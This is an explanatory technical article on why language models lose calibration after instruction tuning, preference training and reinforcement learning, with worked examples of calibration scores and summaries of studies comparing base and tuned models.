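# Why language models lose calibration when they are updated, and how to re-measure it

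## What calibration is and how it is scored

A large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, and it writes an answer by picking tokens one after another. The people and programs that receive its answers often cannot tell which are right, so they rely on the confidence attached to each answer. A model is calibrated when this confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its average confidence is above its accuracy and underconfident when its average confidence is below it.

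Calibration is specific to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompt and the kind of question. Developers often change the weights and the prompt, and any such change can worsen calibration even if accuracy stays the same or rises, though some changes improve calibration.

### Calibration and accuracy

The usual formal definition comes from work on image and text classifiers by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Perfect calibration means that

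P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration describes frequencies over many answers, so it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Evaluators can't test it exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite sample has few answers at any one confidence level. They therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that are correct.

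In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. Suppose each model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. The first gives every answer 99% confidence, so its confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers. The second gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 70% to the other 20, of which 14 are right. The second model is calibrated at both levels, and a person who rechecks only its 20 less confident answers will find six of its ten errors.

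A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. For that, its confidence must also tend to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, so evaluators need more than one score.

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The 110-layer network classified more of them correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

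Both people and software use a model's confidence to make decisions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier studies, note that users tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. Some systems abstain when confidence is low, or hand the case to a larger model or a person. Content filters also act on confidence, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an overconfident filter that passes harmful material as safe. Developers also use models to grade other models, and a miscalibrated grader biases the resulting rankings.

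### Where the confidence number comes from

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to its answer tokens. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, the token probabilities are multiplied together, so length alone lowers the score. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Evaluators often take the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.9 in this example.

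Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its text when asked, such as "80%". Measuring it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a hybrid called P(True). The model is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true, and the probability it gives to the reply "True" is its confidence.

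Agreement among repeated samples is a third signal. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 40 of 50 runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.8. On a question with four options, this share is at least one quarter, even if the model is guessing at random.

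One of these signals can be calibrated while another is far off, because they measure different things. Token confidence reflects how likely the model is to write a particular string, so an answer with several good phrasings has its probability split among them ("Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", in an example from Kadavath and colleagues). Agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and a model can consistently repeat a misconception. A stated percentage is also generated text, and the way a model produces text doesn't force that percentage to equal any internal probability.

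A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence measured from its internal activations or token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy along one direction of their activations, while stated confidence lies along another, nearly at right angles to it (cosine similarity below 0.04). In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and recalibrated token confidence correlated only moderately, at 0.32 to 0.43, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

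A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) pooled the runs of 53 graduate students, who sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full-size GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its answers agreed less. These are 2025 models from one family, so the exact figures will not carry over to current models, but current models probably also give wrong answers consistently.

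Studies disagree about which confidence signal is best calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement over ten samples, which was used to estimate the model's probabilities. Using stated confidence instead of agreement lowered calibration error from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4 on trivia questions, but raised it from 0.216 to 0.265 for Claude 1 on science questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such conflicts. Across five open models and four datasets, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20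 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. A calibration figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which signal the evaluator scored and how they measured it.

### Ten answers, scored

All the common scores take the same two inputs per answer, a confidence and a mark for right or wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, with these confidences:

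| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

Average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.10 overall.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 lies above the diagonal (underconfidence), the point for 0.8 just below, and the point for 0.5 far below (overconfidence). The diagram does not show how many answers each point stands for, so researchers often print a histogram of the confidences beside it.

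Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each by the share of answers in its group:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.14.

This is larger than the overall 0.10 because the underconfident group no longer cancels part of the overconfidence in the other groups. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With only two groups, split just above 0.5, the six answers at 0.8 and 0.9 fall in the same group. Their average confidence is 0.833 and five of the six are right, so their gap is zero and ECE drops to 0.10, although no answer has changed. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each group, so figures from the two methods are not strictly comparable. ECE is also noisy and biased in small samples,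 which matters a good deal when comparing two versions of a model.

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √(0.2 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.25²) = √0.028 ≈ 0.167.

The RMS error gives large gaps more weight, so the bad group at 0.5 raises it above the ECE. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard expert questions, reports this measure from stated confidence, and later benchmarks have copied it. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence into groups of 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, uses groups of 40. In the first *Humanity's Last Exam* results, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with an RMS error of 89%. When almost every answer is wrong, the error roughly equals the stated confidence, so GPT-4o typically stated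 about 90%.

A model can have a low calibration error and still give bad answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of zero. The paper's opposite extreme is a model that always states 0% confidence but is always right, which gives it the maximum error.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It doesn't require sorting answers into groups, and lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01, and a wrong one at 0.8 has 0.64. In the example, the ten squared differences sum to 1.78, so the score is 0.178. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

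Because the answers within each group share one confidence value, the Brier score here splits exactly into two parts. The first, 0.028, is the square of the RMS error. The second, 0.150, comes from groups containing both right and wrong answers, and changing the groups' confidence values cannot remove it. The Brier score therefore depends on calibration, on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones, and on how many it gets right. This means an update can improve the Brier score while making calibration worse. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24 and an ECE of zero. If an update raises its accuracy to 90% and it now always states 100%, its Brier score improves to 0.10 but its ECE worsens to 0.10.

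The same caution applies to leaderboards. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models by the Brier score of their stated confidence on 200 private four-option questions. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that despite reasonable accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103. A human tester answered 70.5% correctly but scored nearly as well, at 0.105, which suggests that the tester's much better use of the confidence scale made up for lower accuracy.

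AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two right answers have confidence 0.9, three have 0.8 and one has 0.5, while one wrong answer has 0.8 and three have 0.5, there are 24 pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answers at 0.9 rank above all four wrong ones (8 points), those at 0.8 rank above three and tie with the fourth (10.5), and the one at 0.5 ties with three (1.5). The AUROC is therefore 20 out of 24, or 0.83.

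If every confidence rises by 0.1, the order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.83. The gaps become 0, +0.15 and +0.35, and ECE rises from 0.14 to 0.20. AUROC therefore can't detect an update that raises all confidences equally, though such an update would ruin any rule of the form "accept everything above 0.85", which now accepts six answers instead of two. This damage is easier to repair than a loss of ranking. It can be corrected with a recalibration map, a function fitted on labelled answers that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence.

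ECE has the opposite blind spot. If the model states 0.6, its average accuracy, for all ten answers, ECE is zero because the answers form one group whose confidence equals its accuracy. But AUROC falls to 0.5, and the confidence carries no information about which answers to trust. The Brier score worsens from 0.178 to 0.24. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore read ECE together with the reliability diagram and the spread of confidence values, and treat a model whose confidence values are tightly clustered as uncalibrated for practical purposes, whatever its ECE.

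### Training stages and kinds of update

A language model usually goes through several stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains the model to maximize the likelihood of example answers. When the examples are instructions and replies, this is called instruction tuning. Preference training moves the model towards answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check as correct, typically with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own outputs, with the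 teacher's probabilities as the target.

An update can be a further round of training or a move to a supplier's new release. It can also leave the weights unchanged, as when an operator edits the prompt or changes a decoding setting such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Changes to the software and hardware that serve the model also count if they can alter its answers or its confidence.

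## What instruction tuning and preference training do to confidence

In most comparisons, a model that has had instruction tuning and preference training is more overconfident than its pre-trained "base" model, even where it answers more questions correctly. The exceptions depend on the training data, the length of training and how researchers measure confidence.

### Why pre-training favours calibrated token confidence

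Pre-training minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, as the Brier score is. Suppose that after a certain kind of question the training text continues with answer A 70% of the time and with answer B otherwise. A model that gives A the probability p has an expected loss of

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

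Its derivative, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, so the model gets the lowest loss by reporting the true frequency.

This training matches the model's probabilities to how often tokens come next in the text, not how often the resulting statements are true. The two roughly agree for exam questions printed with their answers, but differ where many writers repeat the same mistake. The match also holds on average over the training text and may not hold for each narrow kind of question.

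Early measurements fit this account. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the Pythia models, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size. It settled at a low level early in training while accuracy kept rising, so even an undertrained model can be calibrated. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, all eight models did little better than guessing, but the larger ones had lower ECE because they were less confident.

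SFT also maximizes likelihood, so the same argument applies to it. But SFT uses far less data, often with only one reply per prompt, and developers may train on it several times. The model can then lower its loss on those examples by putting almost all its probability on the replies it has seen, without becoming more accurate on new questions.

### How reward training sharpens a calibrated probability

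In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies with high reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, called the reference model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For a single prompt, training maximizes

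Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀(y) its probability under the reference model and p(y) its new probability. The new probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative must be equal for all answers:

r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y)) − β = constant.

Solving for p(y) gives

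p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. The multiplier is exp(2), about 7.39. The first answer's weight becomes 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17 while the second's stays at 0.3, so the first answer's probability rises to 5.17/5.47, or about 0.945. If the reward carries no information about which answer is true, the first answer is still right 70% of the time. A model that always gives its most likely answer is then as accurate as before, but its overconfidence has risen from zero to 0.245. The expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 0.91.

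The size of the effect depends heavily on β. With the same reward gap of 1, the first answer's probability becomes 0.86 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.25. If the gap favours the second answer instead, that answer's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76 at β = 0.5, and it becomes the model's top answer although it is right only 30% of the time.

Overconfidence isn't inevitable, though. Suppose the reward always favours the true answer and the model learns to tell the two kinds of question apart. On the 70% of questions where the first answer is true, the model gives it 0.945, and on the other 30% it gives the second answer 0.76. It is now always right but has an average confidence of 0.89, so it is underconfident. The effect on calibration depends on how much information the reward carries about correctness compared with how far it moves the probabilities. These figures also assume an ideal optimum.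 Real training may stop short of it, and a model can't set its probabilities separately for every prompt, so the formula is a guide to direction and rough size.

DPO starts from the same formula but skips the separate reward model. It treats β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) as the reward and widens the margin between the preferred reply's reward and the rejected one's. For a single pair with a fixed winner, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimizes it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by capping the margin while training Mistral-7B, a small open model, for several passes over the data. Errors made with at least 95% confidence fell by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO. The cap is designed to have no effect in a short run on well-supported preferences, so the result is mainly evidence about prolonged training.

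### Biased reward models and preference collapse

The derivation takes the rewards as given, but they can worsen calibration if the reward model itself favours confident replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is marked as better. They added a random confidence score to each reply, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low, and recorded which version got the higher reward.

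When two replies differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, whether the replies were good or bad. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the models rewarded the worse reply more highly much more often than they did without scores. The test covered a conventional reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can serve as a reward model because of the formula above.

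Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training, asking each to state its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The scores were fairly spread out before the training but clustered near the top afterwards, both with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. Across six datasets, ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened both calibration (higher ECE) and ranking (lower AUROC).

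The link from the biased reward model to the overconfident language model is plausible but indirect. In the ordinary PPO runs, the prompts didn't include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had no requested scores to evaluate. It may also have given higher rewards to assured wording in general, but the RewardBench test did not measure this. Better evidence comes from the repair that Leng and colleagues tried. When the prompts did include a request for confidence, a corrected reward model led to better calibration than the original one.

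Preference collapse, which Xiao and colleagues define as the model favouring the preferred reply more strongly than people do, is a separate cause. It can arise even when the reward model describes people's preferences accurately. Reward models are usually trained so that a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first reply, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, training with β = 1 reproduces the 73%, while β = 0.5 raises it to 88%. If the reference model already gave the preferred reply 70%, training with β = 0.5 raises that to 94.5%, and the minority preference largely disappears from the model's output.

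Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the options A to D whether or not it is correct. Their three DPO-trained models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had ECEs of 0.156 to 0.201 on a mixture of general and medical multiple-choice questions, with accuracy of 62% to 63%. The reliability diagrams show overconfidence, as the theory predicts, but other kinds of sharpening would produce the same diagrams, and the main experiments don't vary the preference data to isolate the cause. They also picked these models because they were poorly calibrated, and report that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so the figures can't be used to estimate the calibration of preference-trained models in general. The paper's remedy, a further round of fine-tuning, lowered the ECE considerably.

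### What the early comparisons found

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known early example, with calibration plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training (all training after pre-training). The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's confidence did so much less closely. Calibration worsened even though average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams stayed the same. The result covers one model, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning.

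Zhu and colleagues studied the training stages separately. For instruction tuning, they trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca contains instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They measured token confidence on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, more with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and the increase grew with each of the three passes over the data. Accuracy stayed broadly stable.

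On MMLU, however, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the base model, and ECE worsened only on later passes. Training on Alpaca also improved calibration early on when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Further passes with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001. They suspect that Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant because its examples are so alike. A plot of the replies' meanings does show tighter clusters for Alpaca, but they describe this explanation as mostly intuition.

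They then ran PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model for three passes and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is limited evidence that RLHF doesn't harm calibration, because the run started from the model whose calibration instruction tuning had already damaged most, and it used LoRA, which had also limited the damage in the earlier stage. A longer run that updates all the weights might still raise ECE.

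The measured effect of tuning on calibration can also depend on the method of measurement. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They derived confidence in three ways: from all the tokens of each option's text, from the least likely token in that text, or from the option's letter. They scored it with ECE and with static calibration error (SCE), which covers the confidence in every option instead of only the chosen one.

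When confidence was taken from all the tokens of the option's text, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B on a sentence-completion test and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU, but SCE for the same cases rose or barely changed. When confidence was taken from the least likely token, SCE fell for Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on two benchmarks, by 1% to 6%. When it was taken from the option's letter, SCE rose for every model on every benchmark. Oh and Hwang regard SCE with the letter as the strictest measure, because the letters share no wording and SCE counts all the options, and they conclude that tuning harms calibration. Their choice is reasonable for multiple-choice exams, but the improvements under other measures are also real, and an application that takes confidence from the answer's full text may well see one of them.

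### Base models and their tuned versions in 2026

Two recent studies repeat the comparison on newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also asked whether the weights or the chat template cause the problem. A chat template is the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant. They tested six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. These are the ECEs for token confidence:

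| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The paper reports average increases in ECE of 13.1% for tuning and another 2.74% for the template, meaning percentage points (0.131 and 0.027 on the table's scale). Tuning roughly tripled the error. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, even though calibration worsened. The Brier score also worsened, from about 0.153 to 0.232, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. In each family, the larger model's ECE rose by at most about half as much as the smaller one's, but three families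 are too few to establish a rule.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options of each question, so their ECEs are not comparable with ECEs computed only on the chosen answer. They also use "instruction tuning" to mean all the training that turns a base model into the developer's released assistant, which can include preference training and reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The 13.1 points are therefore the effect of post-training as a whole.

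When asked for their confidence directly, with P(True), a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high", the tuned models were again worse calibrated than the base models. The template's effect was less consistent. With P(True), it lowered ECE for three tuned models and raised it for the other three.

The same study found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. It placed each option in turn in the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and asked the models how likely the option was to be correct. Average confidence was higher in the assistant's part by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with stated percentages and 0.268 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261. Only one of a question's four options is right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to 198–315% in the assistant's part and 135–243%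 in the user's.

The pattern recurred on school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose stated percentages were 0.112 higher for answers presented as its own. However, the prompts differ in wording as well as in who gives the answer. The prompt for stated percentages asks about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap may come from that difference.

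Huang and colleagues instead used 22,267 free-form questions from two sets of factual trivia and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities as confidence. ECE was much higher in the tuned versions of all five models, rising from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. They stress that the tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with confidence of at least 95%, but this is partly because the tuned models gave high confidence more often. A fairer measure is the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong. By the paper's counts, this was 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the tuned ones. The base models' error rates are about right for that level of confidence, while the tuned models' are far too high.

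Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in this comparison but rose on MMLU, so some of the higher ECE here reflects lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Agreement among repeated answers also became less useful. Huang and colleagues measured this agreement with semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers share one meaning. Its AUROC fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, which is close to chance.

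They also tested three tuned models without the chat template and attribute most of the damage to the weights, but their counts don't fully support this. For Mistral-7B, high-confidence errors rose from 63 in the base model to 1,630 with the template and 864 without it, so about half of the increase remained without the template. That share was about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. These shares are rough, because the paper's counts for Qwen3-8B with its template differ between experiments (1,768 in one and 924 in another). Still, the tuned weights raise overconfidence in all three models. The template seems to matter far more for free-form answers than it did on MMLU, where over 80% of the increase in ECE remained without it, possibly because the template changes how a model phrases a free-form answer, while the MMLU measurement concerns only four letters.

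### Why studies disagree about which stage does the harm

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhu and colleagues. It argues that SFT produces calibrated confidence because it maximizes likelihood, and that PPO, DPO and GRPO (a related reinforcement learning method) produce overconfidence because the model learns to exploit the reward. In experiments on Qwen3-4B, SFT lowered calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable.

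Much of the conflict probably comes from using one name for different kinds of training. Maximum likelihood training calibrates a model to the data it trains on. If it trains on questions like those in the test, with answers it can't easily memorize, SFT should improve calibration on the test. Training on general chat examples may not, and repeated passes over a small, uniform set tend to make the model put too much probability on familiar replies. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the first pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU, but later passes undid the gain.

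A training stage may also appear harmless because an earlier one has already made the model overconfident, as may have happened in the PPO run on the Alpaca-tuned model. Leng and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models too and found further harm from PPO, but they measured stated confidence, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured token confidence, so both results could be correct even for the same model.

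Comparing a base model with a released assistant shows only the combined effect of all the training stages. Such comparisons do suggest that the developer's recipe has a large influence. In Oh and Hwang's letter-based measurements, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase in SCE on every benchmark and Qwen2-72B the smallest, and the models in between ranked in nearly the same order each time. Oh and Hwang attribute this mainly to differences in post-training data and algorithms, since the models have similar architectures. The attribution is tentative, because the models also differ in size and in how well calibrated they were to begin with. To separate the stages, researchers need to apply the same confidence measure to a checkpoint saved after each one. Huang and colleagues did this for one Llama 3.1 8B series and found that both stages contributed. SFT narrowed the range of tokens the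 model considered likely, and preference training then widened the top token's lead, including when that token was wrong.

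## What task fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable answers and distillation do to confidence

Developers who adapt a released model to a task often have questions with known answers. They can train the model to imitate those answers (SFT), use them to check the model's own attempts (RLVR), or show them to a teacher model that guides the model being trained (distillation). These methods can affect the model's confidence quite differently, even when the answers are the same.

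### Why a 0/1 reward favours certainty

Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for a fraction p of them and answer B for the rest, and the model answers A with probability q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

The average reward is linear in q, so whenever p is above 0.5, it is highest when the model always answers A (q = 1). At p = 0.7, for example, the average reward is 0.58 for q = 0.7 and 0.70 for q = 1. SFT on the same questions minimizes log loss, as pre-training does, so its optimum is at the true frequency, q = p = 0.7. The 0/1 reward has its optimum at q = 1, where the model is overconfident by 0.3 even though its most likely answer is right as often as before.

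Most of the experiments below use GRPO as their RLVR algorithm. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this two-answer case, that division changes the size of the training steps but not their average direction.

The simple case omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps q below 1, as in the exp(reward/β) formula for preference training. However, developers often set that penalty near zero in RLVR. Training may also stop early. If it teaches the model to tell the questions apart, some of the added confidence is justified.

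The derivation's most important omission is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Suppose 70 of 100 sampled reasoning texts lead to A and 30 lead to B, and the model then gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. The derivation applies to the model's overall probability of answering A, which is about 0.7. An evaluator who reads the probability of the final letter gets 0.99 in every run.

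### Three objectives on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* compares SFT, GRPO and DPO by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small released assistant, with each method for 1,600 steps, using 35,000 examples from the same tasks. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, it was a form of P(True) in which the model judged its own answer "Yes" or "No", with the two probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The training data included such yes-or-no questions, so all three methods trained this confidence signal directly.

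| Averages over seven tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did best on all three measures. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both. Confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well after GRPO as before, and only DPO made the ranking worse. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays near its maximum.

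The trivia results closely match the reward derivation. The model answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, so the simple case nearly applies. In that case, confidence should jump from 0 to 1 where accuracy passes 50%. The table below sorts the trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups and shows the third to the seventh. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence.

| Group | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
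|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 |
| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 |
| 7 | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 |

Before training, the model's confidence jumped too early, at an accuracy of about 30%. GRPO moved the jump to roughly 50%, the point set by the 0/1 reward. This made the model underconfident about answers that were probably wrong and overconfident about answers that were probably right. After SFT, confidence stayed within 0.08 of accuracy in all five groups.

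Such a jump makes confidence thresholds nearly useless. *Know When You're Wrong* also tested a system that looks up documents when confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system looked up documents.

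### When the model reasons before it answers

Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and tested on that and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. In a separate run, they trained on 500 examples from an OpenAI content moderation set and tested on the rest of it and on XSTest, which checks whether a filter wrongly flags harmless prompts. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, again with accuracy first and ECE second, were:

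| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

Across all three model sizes, SFT had the lowest ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, and GRPO had the highest accuracy in 11. GRPO also lowered ECE in all 12, but mainly because the model got more answers right. If the 8-billion-parameter model was overconfident at every confidence level on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 97% before training, 99% after GRPO and 87% after SFT.

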